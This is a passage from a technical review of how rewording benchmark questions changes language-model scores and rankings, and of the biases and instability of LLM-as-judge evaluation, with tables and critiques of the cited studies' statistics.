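### How evaluators make, check and score rewordings

Thakur and colleagues built a pipeline called BenchDrift that uses language models to reword benchmark problems and test the effect on answers. Pattern detectors first check what a problem contains, such as numbers, names or several sentences, to determine which of 32 transformations fit it. Some transformations change the style, for example by making the request more polite. Others rename the things in the problem, retell it for a chef or a farmer, or reorganise it as a series of smaller questions or pseudo-code. One model writes the new versions. A second model, the validator, rejects any version that would lead a reader who hadn't seen the original to a different answer. For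 example, it should accept changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour" but reject changing "8 days" to "72 hours". The model under test then answers the original and all the surviving versions, and a third model judges its answers against the answer key.

Kostić and colleagues made two new versions of each benchmark. For the first, they told Llama-3.3-70B to replace words with synonyms but keep technical terms. For the second, software parsed each sentence and picked a grammatical change that the sentence allowed, such as from active to passive voice, and the same model then made the change.

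Romanou and colleagues mostly used fixed rules to change the questions. Their software adds typos, deletes small words, splits or merges words, inserts spaces, or pads a question with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. Other versions add a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase each question in three ways, one changing the vocabulary, one changing the syntax, and one with free rewording.

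With a single new version of a benchmark, scoring is easy, because one can subtract the new score from the old one. With many versions of each question, there are other options. Let R be the score on the original wording. Let L be the share of all problems that the model got right originally but wrong in at least one rewording, and G the share that it got wrong originally but right in at least one. Then

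worst case = R − L

best case = R + G

In the worst case, a problem counts as solved only if the model gets every version right, while in the best case it counts if the model gets at least one right.

### Results

Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the best case was 74.7 points above the worst case. These are the results for GSM8K, in percent, with a last column calculated from the others:

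| Model | Worst case | Original | Best case | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 60 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 87.6 | 98.2 | 68 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2 | 86.2 | 98.2 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 82.6 | 97.4 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 48.0 | 88.8 | 91 |
| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4 | 48.0 | 88.6 | 97 |

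The paper concludes that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because these models lose many more answers than they gain. Much of that imbalance follows from the starting scores. A model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points, while one that starts at 9% can lose at most 9. The last column suggests that the stronger models were actually steadier on this benchmark, since Phi-4 lost 59% of the answers it originally had right and Mistral-7B lost 94%.

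The scores are much lower in the worst case than originally, but the ranking of the models hardly changes. Only three of the 28 pairs swap places, and in each of those pairs the original scores were less than 4 points apart.

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to a Qwen model with 235 billion, plus small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points and syntax changes by 1.6. On SQuAD, in which models find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, the average drops were 3.4 and 2.7 points. On AMEGA, a set of medical cases that a model judge marks out of 50, they were 1.25 and 0.54 marks.

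Here too, scores could change a lot while rankings barely changed. MMLU scores fell the most, but Kendall's tau between the original and synonym rankings was 0.98, so only two or three of the 253 pairs of models swapped. Changing the syntax of SQuAD questions lowered scores much less, but tau was 0.87, which means about 16 pairs swapped. The SQuAD sample has 1,000 questions and MMLU has nearly 16,000, so chance probably explains some of those swaps.

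Romanou and colleagues included two proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. The table shows the largest accuracy loss within each group of changes, in points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and ARC.

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
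| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaging the words themselves lowered every model's score, but the damage was heavy. In the typo condition, each word had a 50% chance of being misspelled. Letting Claude reason step by step raised its accuracy, but reduced its average loss under three of the worst word-level changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

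The padding results for Llama-3.1-8B call for more caution. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the question brought its average score to 21.9%, about what guessing would achieve, and to 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. A score that far below guessing suggests a problem with answer extraction, as it did on ARC-Challenge. The scoring filter accepted only an option inside a special tag, so it would have counted any reply without the tag as wrong, even if the answer was correct.

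Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases. One swap between neighbours is enough to count, and it lowers Spearman's rho only from 1 to 0.94. For the three kinds of paraphrase, rho averaged 0.84 to 0.89 without worked examples, which corresponds to two or three such swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks disrupted the ranking much more, with averages of 0.63 to 0.67.

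### Why the worst case is so low

A small failure rate can produce a very low worst case if there are enough rewordings. Suppose that each rewording breaks a fraction q of the answers that the model originally had right, independently of the others. After V rewordings, the worst case is

R × (1 − q)^V

Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. With q at 4.4%, its worst case would fall like this:

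| Number of rewordings | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (%) | 93.4 | 89.3 | 74.6 | 59.6 | 38.0 |

Thakur and colleagues measured 38.2%, so a model that gets about 90% of problems right in any one wording could show a fall of 55 points.

The worst case therefore depends on the number of rewordings as well as the model. When Thakur and colleagues took random subsets of their rewordings, one rewording per problem revealed only 30% of the problems whose results changed under the full set, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%. The paper gives the size of the full set as 20.2 rewordings per problem in one place and roughly 13 in another. With 13, q would have to be 6.6% to produce the same fall.

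Failures cluster on certain problems rather than occurring independently, while other problems hold up under every wording. Pooled over all eight models and three benchmarks, even the mildest transformation, adding white space, broke 11.7% of right answers. If 20 rewordings each did that independently, only 8% of right answers would survive them all, but about 23% survived on average. The 4.4% figure therefore probably understates how often a rewording broke one of Phi-4's answers, because when failures cluster, it takes a higher average rate to produce the same worst case.

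The best case has the reverse problem, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. Someone who guesses at a four-option question 21 times, once for the original and once for each of 20 rewordings, has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.75^21) of being right at least once. The best cases on MMLU ranged from 89.6% to 97.0%, all below that. On a multiple-choice test, these figures are therefore no evidence of a hidden capability, which is how Thakur and colleagues describe a wrong answer that becomes right.

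A model's average score across wordings best predicts how it will do on the next question, but its lowest score is more useful for a service that has to handle the same request in many forms.

### Is it still the same question?

Rewording a question with synonyms can wrongly change the names of theories, as in an example Kostić and colleagues use to illustrate their method. The original MMLU item describes Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and asks which approach expresses it. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, but the synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes "Expectancy-value", another option that names a theory, to "Anticipation-benefit".

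The original item tests whether someone can identify a theory by name, and the new version leaves out the names, though a psychology student could probably still work out the answer. The instruction to keep technical terms evidently failed here, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of their rewordings.

If the synonyms ruined some questions, so that models could only guess at them, each model would lose points in proportion to how far it scored above guessing. Suppose this happened to one question in six. A model at 85%, which is 60 points above guessing, would lose 10 points, and a model at 58% would lose 5.5. The order of the models would stay the same. The actual results are similar. The three models that scored about 85% lost between 8.8 and 9.7 points, the two that scored about 58% lost 5.7 and 7.0, and the ranking barely changed. On SQuAD, where the pipeline had to leave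 the answer text unchanged, synonyms lowered scores by less than half as much as on MMLU.

Real sensitivity to vocabulary could produce a similar pattern, so this doesn't prove that the questions were faulty. It does weaken another of the paper's conclusions, that larger models are less robust on MMLU. The larger models lost more points, but they started with higher scores. The three strongest models lost about 15 or 16% of their lead over guessing, while the two scoring near 58% lost 18 and 21%.

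Thakur and colleagues used a model to screen their rewordings, and they acknowledge that no human checked either this validator or the judge. Their transformations include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which sound like changes a good validator would usually have to reject. In their illustration, a problem about the thickness of four books is reworded so that the "following" book is thinner than the "next" book, though Phi-4 still answered it correctly.

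Phi-4 failed another version of the book problem, one that splits it into a series of smaller questions, and replied that it did not have enough information. The paper's abridged excerpt of this version contains only the questions, without the measurements. If the full version also omitted them, Phi-4's reply was correct. This kind of transformation made 48.9% of the models' originally correct answers wrong, more than any other kind.

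The same transformations tended to lower scores the most across all eight models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Thakur and colleagues infer that fragility is a property of the rewording rather than the model. Faulty rewordings would also produce this correlation, because no model can reliably answer a question that is missing necessary information.

Thakur and colleagues also kept the same generator but changed the validator, which checks the rewordings, and the judge, which marks the answers. The average loss L dropped from 45.9 points to 36.2. They describe shifts of this size as within the confidence intervals, but those intervals are at most 4.4 points either way. About a fifth of the measured loss therefore depended on the choice of validator and judge. The order of the models from most to least fragile stayed almost the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy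 than the size of the effect.

At least one of the GSM8K scores also looks wrong. Qwen3-8B got 48.0%, far behind the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 87.6%. In the paper's worked example, the model correctly added up the price of four apples and two oranges in a shop but reportedly failed when the setting was a farmers' market. It seems more likely that the answer was cut off or misread than that the model couldn't do the sum. If so, this is another scoring artefact like those Hua and colleagues found with templates.

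Romanou and colleagues did the most to check that their changes preserved the meaning of the questions. They picked the four word-level changes most likely to alter it. For each of these changes on each benchmark, three experts compared 35 questions with their changed versions. GPT-5 compared 2,400 pairs and found five in which the change had removed or altered something essential, such as by splitting the phrase "greater than". The experts and GPT-5 agreed on 94% of the cases both judged. Three people also rated the paraphrases on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

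### Why the studies disagree about paraphrases

Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points. The quality of the rewordings explains the differences between studies better than the strength of the models does. Llama-3.3-70B, which was tested in two of the studies, lost 0.8 points when Romanou and colleagues changed the vocabulary and 9.3 when Kostić and colleagues did, although the first figure is an average over six benchmarks and the second is for MMLU alone. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions. Kostić and colleagues used a synonym pipeline that also rewrote the answer options, which often consist of the very terms that a question tests.

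GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have made some questions easier. Two of the Llama models scored up to 3.2 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model standardises the language when it rewrites a question, or that models perform better on model-written text.

Much of the remaining disagreement with Thakur and colleagues comes from the different metrics. Romanou and colleagues compare average scores, in which lost and gained answers cancel out. Thakur and colleagues count changes in both directions, including those from the other rewordings of the same questions. Claude's loss of 0.4 points therefore shows that someone who only wants its overall score can largely ignore this kind of paraphrasing, though Claude may still have answered some questions differently.

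GPT-5 is an exception, with losses of 4.6 to 5.7 points depending on the type of paraphrase. But seven other changes that have little in common, from a persona to extra spaces around punctuation marks, each lowered its score by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Padding left its score within a point of the original. The similar losses seem more likely to come from a shared difference in how those runs were set up than from many separate weaknesses. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

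### How much of the change is randomness?

Romanou and colleagues also use their results to calculate a brittleness score for each model. The score is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from changes within the same item:

brittleness = V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt)

In an invented example with three items, a model gets the first right in every version, the second wrong in every version, and the third right in half of the versions. If the model gets an item right in a fraction p of the versions, the variance within that item is p(1 − p). The variances for the three items are 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.083. Half of all the answers are right, so the total variance is 0.25. The brittleness score is 0.083/0.25, or about 33%.

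The score was roughly a half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two proprietary models. With only one run per version, the formula can't separate answers that changed because of the wording from those that would have changed anyway, so Romanou and colleagues call the prompt component an upper bound. The true share could be much lower, since Llama-3.1-8B often changed its answers when Nalbandyan and colleagues repeated the same prompt.

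Guessing can also inflate the score. A model that guessed afresh at every version of every question would have a brittleness score close to 100%, even though the wording had no influence on its answers. This may be why more than half of the variance on GPQA falls within items, since GPQA is very hard for the small open models that Romanou and colleagues tested. They attribute the result to saturation, meaning that models have reached similar levels of competence, but guessing seems a simpler explanation.

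Thakur and colleagues likewise asked each version once. They set the temperature to 0 and say that this removes sampling noise, but answers can still differ between runs at that setting. A useful control would be to ask the model each original question 20 times and measure the share of questions it gets right every time. Only the gap between that share and the worst case over 20 rewordings would be due to wording.

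### Current frontier models

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are now several generations old. The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that tested 18 models on 544 questions most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

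The questions come in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants. Under the main scoring rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% under this stricter rule. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

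Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 0.978^16, or 70%, of the families. It actually did so in 92.4%, so its errors are concentrated in a few families. The top five models also got at least one answer right in every family, which suggests that they usually have the necessary ability but don't apply it every time.

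These results only partly reflect wording. The variants can change the objects or the layout as well as the words, and repeated attempts at the same question add randomness. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 57 of the families contain only text, and errors of visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. Text-only questions therefore account for at most 27% of wrong answers.

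The scores are also lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. Human raters also missed some questions. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores.

### Agents

Much less is known about how rewording affects agents. None of these four studies gave them reworded tasks. Kelly and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer in a single reply, so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools.

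The closest evidence comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When Romanou and colleagues split words in the problems, scores collapsed almost completely because the models copied the broken words into their programs, which then didn't run. An agent that can run its own code might notice the error and fix it, so this result may not apply to such agents.

However, small error rates add up over a long task. Rojas points out that a model that is right 96 to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, the chance of finishing without an error drops below half at the 23rd step, if errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one.

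Measuring how rewording tasks affects agents' scores will take many runs. The scores vary by several points between single runs of the same tasks, so an evaluator who ran the original and reworded tasks once each could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the wording.

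## Who judges open-ended answers, and with what instructions

Many tasks, such as summarising a report or replying to an upset student, have no answer key because many different answers can be good. Someone has to read each answer and judge it. Evaluators used to pay people to do this, and now often use model judges, which are faster and cheaper. Evaluators seldom check how well the model judges work. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation, in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

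A judge is itself a language model working from a prompt, so its verdicts can change with the same things that change a tested model's answers, such as the wording of an instruction or the order of the options.

### Scores, comparisons and checklists

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, did much to establish the use of models as judges. It has 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, coding and reasoning. GPT-4 either scored each answer from 1 to 10 (pointwise) or compared two answers, with ties allowed (pairwise). Vaugrante and Hagendorff recount that GPT-4 agreed with people on writing and role play about as often as people agreed with each other. It did worse on mathematics and reasoning, but giving it a reference answer helped.

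AlpacaEval's judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the percentage of wins. Judges tended to favour longer answers, so developers could raise this score by making a model wordier. A 2024 version therefore estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Pointwise scores depend on how the judge uses the scale, so two judges can agree on which answers are better while one gives mostly 8s and the other mostly 6s. Pairwise judging avoids this, but the order of the two answers can affect the judge's choice, and comparing every model with every other takes many more calls. With 11 models, each question needs 11 pointwise scores or 55 pairwise comparisons.

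Rubric-based judging replaces one broad verdict with several narrow ones. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how well models tutor students who refuse to work, withdraw or get upset. The judge decides whether an answer meets each of a set of criteria, which come from published case studies and average between two and three per student. An answer passes if it meets at least one, because the criteria describe alternative ways of handling the same difficulty.

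The evaluator still has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 11 models tested, passes 55.8% of the time under one rule but meets only 28.8% of the criteria. The top three models are the same, in the same order, on both measures.

### Position bias

Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Evaluators measure it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. They can then calculate the flip rate, which is how often the verdict changes, or how far one position's share of wins is from a half.

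A judge can have a position bias of zero and still have a flip rate above zero. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders. In 80 pairs it picks the same answer both times, and in the other 20 it picks whichever answer comes first. The first position wins 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%, so the position bias is 0.10 and the flip rate is 20%. If the judge had picked whichever answer came second in 10 of those 20 pairs, the position bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 20%.

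Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found position biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Newer and larger judges were generally less biased, though GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083. The median flip rate among the 16 judges with reported rates was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. Earlier studies found flip rates of 25 to 50%.

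Some of these figures are inconsistent. Without ties, Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate of 7.7% could produce a position bias of at most 0.039, but its reported bias is 0.057. Ties may explain the difference. If a tie counts as a loss for the first position, a judge that often calls ties will look biased towards the second.

Repeating the test does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, yet its judgments were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (0.992) because it favoured the same position each time.

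*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites a study of twelve judges in which position bias was strongest when the two answers were close in quality, which is also when evaluators most need a reliable verdict.

### Length bias

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that evaluators no longer need to pay much attention to length bias under standard pairwise instructions.

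This result is hard to reconcile with how people voted on the same benchmark. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons. The best judges agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were left out. A judge with that level of agreement would have to choose the longer answer at least 55% of the time, and would choose it 64% of the time if its disagreements were unrelated to length. A correlation near zero suggests a figure close to 50%, so the correlation may have been miscalculated.

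A correlation also can't show whether a judge prefers length itself or what the extra words contain. A better test is to add words that carry no information and see whether the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) did this on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. The measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Length bias has therefore shrunk, but it was still easy to detect in these judges.

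### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of models from the same developer. Because the judge's answers may really be better, an evaluator needs outside graders to score the same answers to measure this bias. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 80 and a rival's answers 70, while outside graders give them 75 and 70. The judge scores its own answers 10 points higher than the rival's and the outside graders score them 5 points higher, so the judge's self-preference is 5 points.

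The two large audits, by Norman and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, did not measure self-preference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a possible case of it when they had ten judges mark answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under every set of instructions, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were wrong answers that it accepted. But all the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3.7 Flash might be just as lenient toward other models' answers.

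*TutorCaseBench* offers some evidence against a large self-preference effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the judge and one of the tested models, and it ranked itself third, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The overall ranking barely changed when those two models acted as judges. These results don't rule out a preference worth one place, and judges may be more able to favour related models when they aren't working from narrow criteria.

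### How closely people agree

Researchers usually test model judges against people, but people also disagree with each other, and how much depends on the task. The table includes Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for more raters and can give partial credit for near misses.

| Task | Source of the figure | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the sentiment of a sentence from 1 to 7 | Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 10 crowd workers per sentence | alpha 0.86 |
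| Rating the toxicity of a sentence from 1 to 7 | Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 15 crowd workers per sentence | alpha 0.68 |
| Choosing the better of two answers (PandaLM) | Yang and colleagues | kappa 0.92 |
| Grading technical answers on three levels (Judge's Verdict) | Yang and colleagues | kappa 0.56 |

In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best model judge scored well below people on PandaLM, with a kappa of 0.75, but slightly above them on Judge's Verdict, with a kappa of 0.62. The PandaLM comparison may overstate human performance, because the study left out pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

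Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that model judges agreed with the average human rating at an alpha of about 0.96 for sentiment and 0.91 to 0.94 for toxicity. This is higher than the agreement among the human raters, but it doesn't mean that the models are better raters. Averaging 10 or 15 ratings removes most individual quirks, so the average is easier to agree with than any one person.

Model judges did much worse against expert ratings of how coherent a summary is. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared 25 judges with expert ratings from 1 to 5, each the rounded average of three experts' scores. The best judge matched the expert rating exactly 45% of the time, while always answering 4 would have matched it 35% of the time. Most misses were probably small, though, since when the same judges' ratings changed, they mostly changed by one point.

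These studies used different tasks, so they don't show whether experts agree with each other more than crowd workers do. Expertise should matter most for mistakes like the one about mortgage costs in the bond example.

### Replacing the judge while the answers stay fixed

Yang and colleagues had four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model judge the same answers, and used two other models for comparison. The table shows the percentage of judgments that matched the human labels.

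| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 419 tricky pairs | 46.3 | 67.8 | GLM-5.1, 90.0 |
| PandaLM, 894 pairs on varied topics | 77.9 | 76.9 | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 1,997 pairs with visitors' votes | 62.5 | 68.8 | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2 |
| Judge's Verdict, 200 technical answers | 59.5 | 53.0 | GLM-5.1, 68.0 |

Making the judge almost 20 times larger helped a lot on LLMBar but not at all on PandaLM. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the two smallest Qwen models. The four MiniMax releases performed similarly as judges, and neighbouring releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the pairwise sets.

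In the larger audit, by Norman and colleagues, the effect of changing the judge also depended on the task. These are kappas against the human labels for some of the 21 judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
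| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 |

All 21 judges fall within 13.5 points of each other on MT-Bench, but they are spread over 60.4 points on JudgeBench, where Llama 3.3 70B drops from fifth place to 20th. This is likely because a judge without an answer key has to work out which of two solutions is correct, and some judges can't. Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so those models might do better in normal use.

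Their headline finding is that raw agreement overstates a judge's quality by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, for example, but its kappa was only 0.511. They explain this as the effect of subtracting chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But with that value,

κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

Chance agreement would have to be 69% to account for a kappa as low as 0.511. The gap between raw agreement and kappa more likely arises because they cover different comparisons. Raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, and judges may be poor at recognising ties. Reporting kappa is still sensible, but the gap of 34 to 41 points doesn't measure the effect of chance alone.

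Neither audit tested whether changing the judge alters the ranking of the models it judges. The ranking in which Llama 3.3 70B fell was a ranking of judges.

### When a ranking survives a change of judge

A less accurate judge can shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. Suppose a model truly gives the better answer in a share w of its comparisons with a baseline, and the judge is right with probability a, whichever model wrote the better answer. The measured win rate is then

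wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = ½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½)

A judge that is right 90% of the time turns a true win rate of 70% into 66%, and one that is right 68% of the time turns it into about 57%. Every model's win rate moves towards 50% by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same as long as the judge is right more than half the time and there are enough comparisons. The ranking changes systematically only if the judge's errors favour some models over others, for instance because they write longer answers.

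*TutorCaseBench* tested whether changing the judge changes how models rank. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 re-marked about 4,300 answers from the 11 tested models, using the same criteria and prompt as the original judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Spearman's rho between any two judges' rankings was 0.96 or 0.97, which is what three or four swaps between neighbouring models would produce.

The judges still disagreed on many individual answers. Kappa for whether an answer passed was 0.75 or 0.76. Roughly half the answers passed, so two judges disagreed on about one in eight, or about 49 of the roughly 393 answers from each model. If these disagreements are equally likely to go either way, they shift a model's score by √49, or 7 answers, which is 1.8 points. The models' scores on the full benchmark range from 31.7% to 55.8%, so shifts of this size can change the order of models with close scores but can't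 reverse the whole ranking.

This ranking stayed stable partly because the gaps between the models were fairly wide, the judges were all strong, and the criteria were specific. A benchmark that used weaker judges to choose between similar models on general quality would lack all three advantages.

High agreement between judges also doesn't show that the criteria are good, because all three used the same ones. The benchmark's developers partly addressed this by rebuilding the whole test from a quarter of the source papers, with GPT or Claude models in place of Gemini. The new rankings correlated with the original ranking at 0.93 and 0.94.

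### Changing the rating scale and the amount of detail

Even with the same judge, an evaluator has to choose what instructions to give it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, using four scales and three prompts. The shortest prompt stated the task and scale, and the longest added explanations, a procedure and more examples. They converted every rating to a 1-to-7 scale and defined bias as the judge's average rating minus the average human rating.

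The average bias was small, at 0.11 points in either direction. But changing only the scale could move a judge's bias by as much as 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. Most of this effect came from toxicity ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. A judge may read 0 as neutral and give it to a harmless sentence. When the ratings are converted to a scale from 1 to 7, that 0 becomes 4, halfway to the most toxic rating. Longer prompts that explained what the numbers meant reduced the problem. With the −3 to 3 scale excluded, changing the scale moved the toxicity judges' bias by only 0.07 points on average.

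The 0.93 therefore reflects one badly suited scale more than scales in general. Scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 gave slightly smaller errors than the two seven-point scales.

The choice of scale and prompt also affected which judge looked best. GLM-5.3 ranked first in agreement with people under four of the twelve toxicity designs, but ninth of ten under two others. Comparing judges under a single design can therefore be misleading, although many judges were so close that small changes were enough to reorder them.

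### Rewording the judge's instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges give the same verdicts when their instructions are paraphrased. They crossed 33 pairings of a dataset and a type of judgement with five judges and five wordings, giving 825 conditions. One paraphrase changed the question "Is the response understandable?" to whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend".

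When model judges worked from paraphrased instructions, agreement between wordings fell to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24, the paper's main result. For comparison, five runs with exactly the same prompt, at a temperature close to zero, gave 0.89, and people who worked from the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

However, the paper's own table of results by judge and task gives an average of 0.40:

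| Judgement | Type of answer | Mean kappa, five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported by the evidence? | 1 to 5 | 0.69 |
| Is the answer correct, given a reference? | 1 to 5 | 0.47 |
| Is the reply interesting? | Yes or no | 0.39 |
| Is the reply specific? | Yes or no | 0.39 |
| Does the text have the same content as a reference? | 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| Is the reply understandable? | Yes or no | 0.31 |
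| How good is the answer overall? | 1 to 10 | 0.28 |
| Is the reply good overall? | Yes or no | 0.26 |

The text also gives averages of 0.21 for yes-or-no questions and 0.28 for rating scales. These fit the headline figure, so the paper appears to contain two sets of calculations. The main conclusion holds with either set, because even 0.40 is far below the figure for repeated runs, but at 0.40 the drop is about 0.49 rather than 0.65.

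The figures for human agreement are less certain. Subasic and colleagues report four measures of agreement among people, ranging from 0.63 to 0.80, which they say they normalised to run from 0 to 1. If that means they converted them from a scale of −1 to 1, a reported kappa of 0.80 was originally 0.60. People would still be more consistent than the average judge, but by a much smaller margin.

The paraphrases may also have changed the task slightly. For example, something can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, and annotators rated the equivalence of the prompt pairs at 76 out of 100. On rating scales, kappa also counts a change from 7 to 8 as the same amount of disagreement as a change from 1 to 10.

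Random sampling can lower agreement as much as rewording the prompt can. When Subasic and colleagues repeated the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39, about the same as the average across paraphrases at a temperature near zero.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of wording for each judge separately and subtracted the judge's own randomness. Their benchmark, JudgeSense, gives each of 880 items to a judge under two differently worded instructions. The Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which the verdict stays the same:

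JSS = (number of identical verdicts) / (number of pairs)

A score of 1 means that rewording never changed the verdict. The score doesn't take account of whether the verdict was right, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way also gets 1. To allow for randomness, Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated each prompt unchanged and calculated

ΔJSS = JSS between wordings − JSS between repeats

For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave a summary the same coherence rating under both wordings 77.2% of the time, and under repeats of one wording 99.2% of the time. Rewording therefore cost it 22 points of agreement. These are the averages over the judges whose scores could be interpreted:

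| Task | Possible answers | Cost of rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the summary hold together? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Same ratings, reduced to high or low | 2 | 7.4 |
| Is the statement factually correct? | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 |

Most of the extra instability on summaries comes from having five possible answers. Reducing them to two removes almost 60% of it. Newer judges were not consistently more stable, but some were. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6 points on summaries, while an older Gemini Flash model lost 30.

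These losses look much smaller than those Subasic and colleagues found, even for questions with two answers. The two studies used different measures and mostly different judges. The tasks also differ, because whether a statement is true is a more definite question than whether a reply is interesting.

Subtracting the judge's randomness can hide instability. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating under two wordings only 61.6% of the time, but it agreed with its own repeats just 67.0% of the time. The difference between these figures, its ΔJSS, is −5.4 points. That looks much better than Llama's −22, although DeepSeek's ratings changed more often. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where agreement between repeats is below 90%.

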